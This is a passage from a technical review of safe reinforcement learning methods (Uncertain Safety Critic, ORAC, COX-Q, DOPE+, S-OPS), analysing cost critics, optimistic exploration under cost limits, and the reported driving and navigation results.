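The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. COX-Q's exploration rule changes direction when higher reward and lower cost conflict, and it shortens the exploration step when the estimated cost would exceed the limit. Conflicts occurred in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 training steps, and Li and colleagues note that the exploration steps were small early in training. COX-Q therefore explored little beyond its ordinary policy at that stage, so the comparison between ORAC's rule and no optimistic exploration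 is more informative. No version removed only the bias, so the experiment doesn't show how many violations the bias caused.

#### Restoring a signal

Some remedies make better use of the few costs in the data. Li and colleagues suggest prioritised replay, which trains more often on informative transitions. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) spreads the cost of a failure over the steps that led to it. For example, step costs of 0, 0, 0 and 10 might become 1, 2, 3 and 4. The total is still 10, so the constraint and the best policy stay the same, but the critic can now learn from non-zero costs at the steps before the failure. Redistribution still requires at least one recorded failure.

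Random prior functions can create disagreement even if there are no costs in the data, because they make it unlikely that all the critics predict zero for an unfamiliar state. Their effect on the robot's behavior depends on their scale. If they vary around zero with a standard deviation of 3, a robot with k = 1 has a bound of about 3 for the unfamiliar doorway, which is below the limit of 10, so it drives through. To raise the bound above the limit, the standard deviation would have to be more than 10. The robot would then stay out of a dangerous room, but also out of every safe room that looked equally unfamiliar.

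### The Uncertain Safety Critic

A critic can avoid underestimating cost and still be of little use to the policy. Suppose three steering angles have true costs of 0, 2 and 8. A critic that predicts 4, 6 and 12 overestimates every cost, but its predictions still rise with the true cost. A critic that predicts 9 for all three also never underestimates, but it gives the policy no more guidance than one that always predicts zero.

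Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that conservative safety critics tend to produce such flat cost maps. Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), uses one critic instead of an ensemble and aims to overestimate cost only where the critic is uncertain. It has four parts:

1. *Influence.* For each recorded state and action in a batch, the algorithm estimates how strongly the critic's weights depend on that one sample. Let g be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, written as a column. The score is

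   u = gᵀ · (Σ g_i g_iᵀ + δI)⁻¹ · g

   where the sum covers the whole batch, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small number that makes the inverse possible. If a critic had a single weight and all the gradients were 1, the score would be about 1 for a lone sample and 0.01 for one of a hundred similar samples.

2. *Weighting.* The algorithm turns the score into a weight of log(1 + u), and doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

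3. *Targeted overestimation.* An extra term in the critic's loss compares the recorded action with random alternatives in the same state. The loss is higher when the alternatives appear safer, so training raises their predicted cost. The weight from the previous step sets the strength of this effect.

4. *Refinement.* The algorithm picks the most uncertain samples and trains the critic towards an average of the costs of nearby samples that it predicts with confidence. Closer neighbours count more. With costs of 0 and 4 at distances of 1 and 3, the target is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1. A penalty keeps the new predictions from moving too far from the old ones.

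The paper's formulas don't fully match this description. The extra term in step 3 is printed with the opposite sign, so minimising it would lower the predicted cost of the alternatives. The influence score u can't be above 1 for a sample in the batch. With 64 samples and tens of thousands of weights, the exact formula would give nearly every sample a score close to 1, unless their gradients were almost the same. How well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar samples therefore depends on how the program approximates the matrix.

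Bethell and colleagues also give a proof that random alternatives make the critic more cautious than alternatives drawn from the policy. This is plausible because a policy that avoids costly actions rarely proposes them. But the final bound subtracts log m, where m is the number of alternatives. With m = 64, this is about 4.2, so the bound guarantees an increase only if the costly actions are more than 4.2 standard deviations above the critic's lowest prediction.

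Refinement is meant to stop the critic from penalising poorly covered regions forever. It can break the avoidance loop without another visit, but it adds no new information about the environment. If the nearest samples on both sides of a small hole have a cost of zero, the target for the space between them is also zero. If a rare accident is an influential sample with mostly safe neighbours, refinement would lower its predicted cost. The ordinary training target raises it again, so the resulting prediction depends on the balance between the two.

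#### Gradient errors and training costs

Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with the true map on CarGoal2, a task in which a car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. The mean squared error of the cost gradients was 0.58 for a standard critic, 1.95 for a conservative critic and 0.10 for USC. The reported 83% reduction is relative to the standard critic. The conservative critic did best on a separate measure of how clearly the map separated hazardous areas from safe ones, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.08 for USC. A critic can therefore separate hazardous areas from safe ones even when its cost gradients are less accurate.

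They also trained agents on six tasks, with five runs per method. All three critics used DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG on its own, with no safety mechanism, served as a baseline. The table shows the average cost per episode during training.

| Task | Limit | DDPG | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
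| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

According to the abstract, USC reduces safety violations by about 40%. In the short version for the AAMAS 2026 conference, Bethell and colleagues specify that the "nearly 40%" result on CarButton1 is relative to DDPG. USC's cost was 6.02 and DDPG's was 9.50, a 37% reduction. USC's cost on that task was 8% higher than the conservative critic's.

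USC also exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks, though only slightly on CarGoal2. Its advantage was clearer in reward. On CarButton1, it earned 6.38, compared with 5.48 for the conservative critic and 5.12 for the standard one. Removing refinement raised the training cost on all six tasks, for example from 6.32 to 8.02 on CarButton2. On HalfCheetah, however, the version without refinement earned much more reward (6.64 versus 3.76).

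#### Low costs from failing the task

After training, Bethell and colleagues tested each method in ten deployment runs per task. The table shows the average cost and, in brackets, the share of runs that completed the task. The cost limit is 5 on all three tasks.

| Method | CarGoal2 | CarButton1 | CarButton2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian | 25.1 (100%) | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| CPO | 21.5 (100%) | 43.7 (100%) | 47.3 (100%) |
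| Standard critic | 31.2 (100%) | 0.0 (50%) | 0.0 (0%) |
| Conservative critic | 27.0 (100%) | 7.9 (70%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| USC without refinement | 26.3 (100%) | 22.2 (100%) | 24.0 (100%) |
| USC | 20.3 (100%) | 15.9 (100%) | 13.6 (100%) |

PID Lagrangian had no cost on the two button tasks, but it never pressed the correct button. Its average reward was 0.07 on both, which suggests that the car made almost no progress. The standard critic did the same on CarButton2. A table of costs alone would make these policies look the safest. On CarButton1, though, the standard critic completed half of its runs without any cost, so failure doesn't fully explain its result.

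These failures aren't clear evidence that pessimism about uncertainty prevents learning. Neither PID Lagrangian nor the standard critic adds a margin for uncertainty, and the conservative critic, which deliberately overestimates cost, completed more of the button runs than either. It succeeded less often than USC, which is consistent with excessive caution, but the experiment doesn't show that it avoided safe regions because they were unfamiliar.

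USC, CPO and the version without refinement all completed every run. Refinement wasn't necessary for success, but it came with lower costs on all three tasks. USC's average costs were still well above the limit, and about four times as high on CarGoal2. With only ten runs, the standard error on that task is almost 8, so USC's apparent advantage over the conservative critic there could be due to chance.

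The units make it harder to tell how far USC exceeded the limit, if it did. The paper's task description gives a cost of 0.2 for each contact with a hazard, so averages over ten runs could end in hundredths, such as 20.32. But every deployment average on the car tasks is a multiple of 0.1, as would be expected if deployment counted each contact as 1. In that case, the 20.3 on CarGoal2 would be about 4.1 in the units of the limit, and USC would have stayed within the limit.

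The experiments also don't show whether the influence score is better than disagreement between critics, because they don't include an ensemble method such as CAL. USC needs only one cost critic, but its extra calculations slow it down. On the four car tasks, a run took 12 to 20 hours, compared with 6 to 12 hours for the other methods.

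## Exploring optimistically under a cost limit

Off-policy learning lets a robot collect data with a different policy from the one it is learning. The robot can train a cautious policy for later use while acting on a bolder one, so that the critics get some data about unfamiliar states. The designer has to decide how far the bolder policy may depart from the cautious one and how much harm it may do while collecting data.

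### Shifting the mean action

Soft Actor-Critic trains its policy on the lower of two reward critics' predictions. With two critics, this equals μ − σ, which is a lower confidence bound on reward. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) argue that such a bound makes the agent explore badly. Suppose the robot usually drives at 1 metre per second, where both critics predict a return of 10. At 1.2 metres per second they predict 9 and 13. The lower bound there is only 9, so training pulls the policy back towards 1 metre per second and shrinks the random variation around it. The robot then rarely drives fast enough to find out which prediction is right, a problem Ciosek and colleagues call pessimistic underexploration. The same loop, with cost in place of reward, keeps a robot with a high cost bound out of the doorway.

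They also point out that the policy varies its actions equally in both directions around the mean. It has usually just moved away from one side and has plenty of data there, so half of the variation is mostly wasted.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), keeps the learned policy as it is and derives a separate exploration policy from it at every step. It first forms an upper bound on reward:

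Q_UB(s,a) = μ(s,a) + β · σ(s,a)

where β sets the degree of optimism. It then moves the mean action in the direction that raises this bound fastest:

m_E = m_T + √(2δ) · Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here m_T and m_E are the mean actions of the learned policy and the exploration policy, Σ is the covariance matrix of the learned policy's actions, and g is the gradient of Q_UB at m_T. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action distributions differ, can be at most δ.

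With a single action such as speed, the formula simplifies to a shift of √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction that raises the upper bound. If the robot's speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ is 0.5, the mean moves from 1 to 1.1 metres per second, whether the bound rises steeply or gently. The shift shrinks as the policy's standard deviation shrinks. Ciosek and colleagues write in their introduction that the upper bound determines the covariance of exploration, but the formula leaves the policy's covariance unchanged. A policy that has already become very narrow around a false peak therefore explores only a little further with OAC than without it.

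The limit δ keeps exploration near m_T, the only region where the algorithm's straight-line approximation of the upper bound is accurate. It also makes off-policy learning more stable, because the data come from a similar policy, and makes a catastrophic action less likely, because the shift is small. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021) drops the limit and instead corrects the policy update for the mismatch in the data. That may help learning, but an agent with a cost limit would lose the protection against catastrophic actions that δ provides.

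Optimism affects only which actions the agent tries. The critics and the learned policy still train on the lower bound, so an estimate that is too high can influence them only through the data it leads the agent to collect. Both critics share one training target, which tends to hide disagreement about later steps, but the estimate was still useful in tests. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of five running tasks, OAC reached a return of 5,033 (90% confidence interval about ±147), compared with 4,586 (about ±117) for Soft Actor-Critic. When Ciosek and colleagues shifted the mean towards actions with a higher lower bound instead of a higher upper bound, performance fell on the humanoid and changed little or not at all on the other tasks.

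### Low bounds on cost

ORAC, by McCarthy and colleagues, extends OAC to constrained problems. It builds on Worst-Case SAC, which limits the CVaR of the cost. It uses optimistic bounds for both reward and cost, an upper bound for reward and a lower bound for cost.

In the earlier example with two quantile critics, subtracting the disagreement instead of adding it gives a cost of 13 for the worst half of outcomes, compared with 17 for the average and 21 for the upper bound.

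The exploration policy shifts its mean towards a higher value of

Q_UB(s,a) − λ̄ · C_LB(s,a), with λ̄ = max{0, λ − (d − C_LB)}

where C_LB is the lower bound on cost and d is the limit. The adjusted weight λ̄ has the same form as the effective weight in CAL with ρ = 1, but it uses the low end of the cost estimate. Suppose λ is 0.4 and d is 15. With a lower bound of 13, λ̄ is zero and the robot explores as if cost did not matter. If it used the average of 17, the weight would be 2.4. More disagreement lowers C_LB and with it the weight on cost, so ORAC can be at its least cautious where its critics know least.

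McCarthy and colleagues also allow large shifts. Their published formula initially shifts the mean action by four standard deviations, and this distance falls to zero during training.

### A maze with a guard

GuardedMaze, the main test of ORAC, is a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal by one of two routes. The short route passes through a cell that may contain a guard. Crossing that cell incurs a cost of 20 with a guard and 2 without, and the agent cannot observe in advance whether there is one. The long route has a fixed cost of 4 but takes more steps, each of which lowers the reward.

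The cost limit is 5. If the guard is there 15% of the time, the short route has an expected cost of 0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 2 = 4.7, so an ordinary constraint on expected cost allows it. McCarthy and colleagues applied the limit to the worst 5% of outcomes instead. The short route costs 20 in those outcomes, so only the long route is acceptable.

They trained each method with ten random seeds for 500,000 steps. The table shows how many runs ended with a policy that takes the long route.

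| Chance of a guard | Lagrangian SAC | Worst-Case SAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The Lagrangian version of SAC took the short route, as expected of a method that limits the average cost. In its failed runs, Worst-Case SAC settled on policies that took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to overestimated costs for the long route, which kept the agent from exploring it.

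Each method had only ten runs, so the gap in either row could be due to chance. If the two risk-averse methods were equally good, a gap this large in ORAC's favour would occur about 4% of the time in the first row and 3% in the second. Pooling both rows lowers this to about 0.3%, so the advantage is probably real.

The evidence that ORAC also learns faster is weaker. At a guard probability of 15%, ORAC took an average of 230,000 steps to reach the solution and Worst-Case SAC took 308,000, but failed runs were counted as 500,000 steps. The six successful runs of Worst-Case SAC must therefore have averaged about 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC's average, though those runs may have had easier seeds.

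Agents in the maze can show two kinds of caution. An agent that avoids the short route is averse to chance, and more data would only confirm that the route is risky. The long route has no such risk, so an agent avoids it only because of a mistaken estimate, which a few visits would correct. ORAC keeps the first kind of caution in its learned policy and relaxes the second while it explores. The experiment doesn't show whether optimism about cost or about reward made the difference, since ORAC used both. σ was also a rough estimate because there were only two cost critics. In early experiments the agents didn't explore the long route enough, so McCarthy and colleagues placed a bonus of 1 in the corner of the grid to draw them towards it.

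### Navigation and heating

The evidence from larger tasks is mixed. In Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, McCarthy and colleagues trained a simple robot to reach goals and press buttons. They set a limit of 10 on the average cost of either the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes, and the table shows costs for the same fraction.

| Task | Fraction | Reward, Worst-Case SAC | Reward, ORAC | Cost, Worst-Case SAC | Cost, ORAC |
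|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1 | quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

McCarthy and colleagues call the results an improvement and describe ORAC's reward in the last row as significantly higher. But if the spreads they report are standard deviations over the ten seeds, none of the differences in the table reaches two standard errors. Changing ORAC's own hyperparameters had larger effects. In the setting from the table's third row, ensembles of 2, 3, 5 and 8 cost critics gave worst-half costs of 9.9, 14.6, 9.6 and 14.1. These costs show no trend with ensemble size, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

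ORAC's advantage was clearer in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent controls a building's heating and cooling, stores energy in a battery and copes with random power cuts. The reward is higher when the agent draws less electricity from the grid, and the cost measures how far the indoor temperature is from the desired one. ORAC had a reward of −1,299 and Worst-Case SAC −1,418, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Both kept the average cost of their worst 5% of episodes within the limit of 720, at 703 and 700. Lagrangian SAC had a much better reward of −606, but the cost of its worst episodes averaged 861.

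These are all test costs. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC, like Worst-Case SAC, doesn't guarantee safe exploration and aims for a policy that is safe after training.

### COX-Q: a limit on the exploration step

A robot that learns among people needs a limit on the cost of its optimistic exploration. Li and colleagues designed COX-Q, presented at ICLR 2026, to impose such a limit. It starts from OAC's formula and chooses the direction and length of the shift separately.

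If the average predicted cost at the current mean action is within the limit, COX-Q explores in the direction that raises the upper bound on reward. If the cost is over the limit, COX-Q starts from the combined direction g_r − λg_c, where g_r is the gradient of the upper bound on reward and g_c is the gradient of the lower bound on cost. This direction can still increase cost if the reward gradient is large, so COX-Q checks for this conflict and removes it.

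Suppose the robot controls steering and acceleration, which vary independently and by the same amount, and there is a hazard to its left. One unit of acceleration raises the reward estimate by 2 and the cost estimate by 1. One unit of steering to the left raises the cost estimate by 1 and doesn't change the reward estimate. With λ = 0.5, the combined direction is 1.5 units of acceleration and 0.5 units of steering to the right. This raises the cost estimate by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is a conflict. COX-Q replaces it with the closest direction that doesn't raise the cost estimate, which is 1 unit of acceleration and 1 unit of steering to the right. The cost estimate stays the same, and the reward estimate still rises by 2.

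If the combined direction would lower the reward instead, the algorithm makes the corresponding correction for reward. The paper also gives a formula for both conflicts occurring at once, but this can't happen, because a weighted sum of the "more reward" and "less cost" directions can't make both worse.

*Length.* Let r be the room left under the limit, meaning d minus the average predicted cost, and let s be the rate at which that cost rises along the chosen direction. The length of the shift is

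- the full length that δ allows, if s is negative
- zero, if s is positive and the predicted cost is already over the limit
- the smaller of the full length and r/s, if s is positive and there is room left.

With a cost limit of 10, a predicted cost of 8 and a rise of 4 per unit of shift, the robot may shift by at most 0.5. The rule uses the critics' average prediction, with no margin for their disagreement. At the doorway, the critics predict costs of 5 and 11, so the rule allows the predicted cost to rise by 2, although the upper bound is already above the limit.

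δ itself changes more slowly. It rises when recent episodes have cost less than the limit and falls when they have cost more. Because this adjustment uses measured costs, it can correct for critics whose estimates are too low, but only after the robot has incurred those costs.

COX-Q's truncated quantile critics drop the highest reward quantiles and the lowest cost quantiles from the training target. According to the paper's settings, Li and colleagues used cost truncation only in the running tasks. They turned it off in navigation because dropping too many quantiles can slow learning when costs are rare, as they are there.

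In the running tasks, optimistic exploration raised training costs under both ORAC's rule and COX-Q's, but costs under COX-Q's rule stayed near or below the limit. The main text gives this limit as 5 and the appendix gives it as 25, so it is unclear how strict it was.

### The driving tests

Li and colleagues also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, including the intersection scenario where ORAC had nearly five times as many training accidents as CAL. In the three scenarios, a car has to overtake on a two-lane highway, turn left across an intersection without traffic lights, or turn left at a T-junction. A collision or leaving the road incurs a cost of 10 and ends the episode, and a car that hasn't reached its goal after 60 seconds times out. After 512,000 training steps, each policy drove 2,000 test runs per scenario. Both accident columns in the table count collisions and off-road events.

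| Scenario | Method | Accidents in tests | Timeouts in tests | Accidents in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | CAL | 193 | 1 | 1,544 |
| | ORAC | 100 | 887 | 3,215 |
| | COX-Q | 103 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | CAL | 24 | 1 | 739 |
| | ORAC | 19 | 12 | 3,589 |
| | COX-Q | 14 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | CAL | 36 | 17 | 1,675 |
| | ORAC | 33 | 86 | 3,837 |
| | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

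In overtaking, ORAC had about as few accidents as COX-Q, but its car timed out before reaching the goal in 887 of 2,000 runs. Among the runs that didn't time out, 9% ended in an accident, compared with 5% for COX-Q. Although ORAC explores optimistically, it learned an overly cautious policy in this task. Li and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that resolving conflicts between the gradients prevents excessive caution as well as accidents.

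COX-Q had about half as many training accidents as ORAC in overtaking and at the T-junction, and less than a third as many at the intersection. Compared with CAL, which has no optimistic exploration, COX-Q had 8% more accidents in overtaking, 7% more at the T-junction and 52% more at the intersection.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how long the car will be in use. In overtaking, COX-Q had 121 more accidents than CAL during training and 90 fewer in 2,000 test runs. If both policies kept their test accident rates, COX-Q would make up for the extra training accidents after about 2,700 runs. At the T-junction it would take about 16,000 runs, and at the intersection about 77,000.

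The cost limit was 0.01, which at a cost of 10 per accident allows one accident in 1,000 runs. No method came close to meeting it, and COX-Q's best result, 14 accidents in 2,000 runs, was seven times the allowed rate. Li and colleagues chose a limit that the car would nearly always exceed during training, so the conflict rule applied often. They also switched off the adjustment of δ because it would have stopped exploration. The length rule then allowed a full shift if the predicted cost didn't rise and no shift otherwise.

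Each method had only one training run, so another seed could have changed these results considerably. Li and colleagues built the ORAC in the table on COX-Q's critics because the original code was not available and their own implementation was unstable on this task. This makes the comparison of exploration rules cleaner, but the results are weaker evidence about ORAC as published.

Li and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the uncertainty estimate. All the critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, so their updates are strongly correlated and they may agree about actions unlike any in the data. Their disagreement would then be low for actions that optimism should lead the car to explore. Li and colleagues suggest using random prior functions or critics with different output formats, but they tested neither.

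### Guarantees when the agent can count its visits

Researchers can prove that an agent stays within its cost limit in every episode when the problem is small and tabular, meaning the agent can list all states and actions and count how often it has tried each. Unlike ORAC, the algorithms with these proofs use optimistic bounds on reward and pessimistic bounds on cost.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm of this type called DOPE+. An episode has H steps, and there are S states, A actions and K episodes. After N visits to a state and action at a given step, the average of the observed costs is, with high probability, no further from the true expected cost than

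R = √( ln(HSAK/δ) / N )

where δ now sets the chance that the bounds fail. With H = 10, S = 20, A = 4, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 20.5. A hundred visits then give a margin of 0.45 for a cost between 0 and 1, and ten thousand visits give 0.045. The logarithm is there because the bounds have to hold for every state, action, step and episode at once.

Each episode then goes as follows:

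1. The algorithm sets a cautious cost for every state and action, equal to the observed average plus R plus a second margin U. The margin U covers errors in the estimated probabilities of moving from one state to another.
2. It sets an optimistic reward by adding multiples of the same two margins. The multiples are large enough to offset the effect of the caution about cost, which would otherwise hold back exploration.
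3. It solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose total cautious cost is within the limit.
4. It runs this policy for one episode and updates the counts.

If the margins hold, a policy's true expected cost is at most its cautious cost, which the linear program keeps within the limit. Yu and colleagues use this to prove that, with probability at least 1 − 14δ, the true expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

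They also bound the regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always running the best safe policy. For a large number of episodes, it grows in proportion to

H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / (d − b)

apart from logarithmic factors, where b is the expected cost of a safe policy that the agent knows from the start. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many episodes lead to about ten times the total loss, so the average loss per episode shrinks to a tenth.

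The constants in the proof are very large. Yu and colleagues tested DOPE+ on a problem with three states, 30 steps per episode and 200,000 episodes, and reported no violations. By the formula in their theorem, U would still be above 100,000 per step at the end of that experiment, although the true cost of a step is at most 1. No policy would have passed the test with margins that large, so the experiment presumably used much smaller ones, which the proof doesn't cover.

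### Why the agent needs a safe policy to start from

Before the first episode, every count is zero and every cautious cost estimate is high, so the linear program has no solution. DOPE+ therefore first runs the known safe policy until the margins have shrunk enough, which takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/(d − b)². If the known policy only just satisfies the limit, this phase is very long.

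A method called S-OPS mixes the safe policy with a new one instead of waiting. At the start of each episode it picks the safe policy with probability

p = (w − d) / (w − b)

where w is the upper bound on the new policy's cost. With a limit of 10, a safe policy that costs 6 and a bound of 14, p is one half, and the expected cost is at most 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 14 = 10. This gives a way out of the avoidance loop. Even if the bound for driving through the doorway is 100, the robot may go through in 4/94, or about 4%, of episodes. The unused part of the safe policy's budget pays for these visits. If the safe policy costs 9.9, however, the robot may go through only about once in 900 episodes.

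The guarantee covers the average over this random choice, so the expected cost may be as high as 14 in the half of the episodes that run the new policy. This is harmless for many small costs, but if the robot might injure someone, the fact that it could have picked the safe policy does little to protect that person.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce the dependence on a good starting policy. Let m be the safety margin of the known policy, which is d − b, and let M be the largest margin that any policy could achieve. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a margin of at least M/2, while staying within the limit throughout, and then uses that policy as the safe one. After T episodes its regret is of the order of

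√T / M + 1/(mM)

They also show that S-OPS has a regret of order √T/m. With a million episodes, m = 0.1 and M = 2, and ignoring other factors, the regret is 10,000 for S-OPS and 505 for MA-OPS. No algorithm that satisfies the constraints in every episode can improve on MA-OPS by more than logarithmic factors, even when the rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

An algorithm that starts without a safe policy can't avoid some violations. Among the earlier methods in Zuo and Stradi's comparison, the best one that starts this way limits its total violation to a nonzero amount that doesn't grow with T. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) instead bounds the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy that has no violation. This guarantee applies to the returned policy's cost at test time, not to the cost during training.

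### From counts to neural networks

A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so its counts would stay at zero or one. The closest extension of the theory replaces counts with features. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, assume that rewards, costs and transitions are linear functions of a known list of features. In the one-step version of their method, the margin for an action with feature vector a is proportional to

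√( aᵀ (I + Σ a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹ a )

where the sum covers all earlier actions. It is large when a points in a direction that few of them have explored. The influence score of the Uncertain Safety Critic has nearly the same form, but its features are the gradients of a network and change as the network learns.

Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm runs the known safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's safety is still uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of K, the total number of episodes. The algorithm satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability, its regret grows with √K, and its running time doesn't depend on the number of states. Kitamura and colleagues describe theoretical results beyond the tabular case as scarce, and their own still assumes that the linear structure is exactly right.

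The proof does not carry over to an ensemble of neural critics, for three reasons. First, a count-based margin has a known probability of failure because it follows from a theorem about averages of independent observations, but no such theorem covers the disagreement σ. Second, the linear program finds a policy that satisfies the cautious constraint before the episode starts, whereas a Lagrangian method only moves towards one and may exceed the limit for thousands of steps on the way. Third, ORAC and COX-Q both explore with a low or average estimate of cost, but the proof requires a high one.

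The most important difference arises where there is no data. A count-based margin is largest at zero visits and can't shrink until the agent visits the state, whereas critics can all give similarly low cost estimates for a state that none of them has data about.

Suppose the mixing rule of S-OPS uses an ensemble's upper bound. The limit is 10, the safe policy costs 6, and going through the doorway has a true cost of 30. The critics predict 5 and 11, so with k = 1 the bound w is 11, and the rule chooses the safe policy with probability p = 1/5. The robot goes through the doorway in the other 80% of episodes, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 30 = 25.2, which exceeds the limit. A count-based bound would start at the highest possible cost, say 100, so the robot would go through in about 4% of episodes and its expected cost would be about 7.
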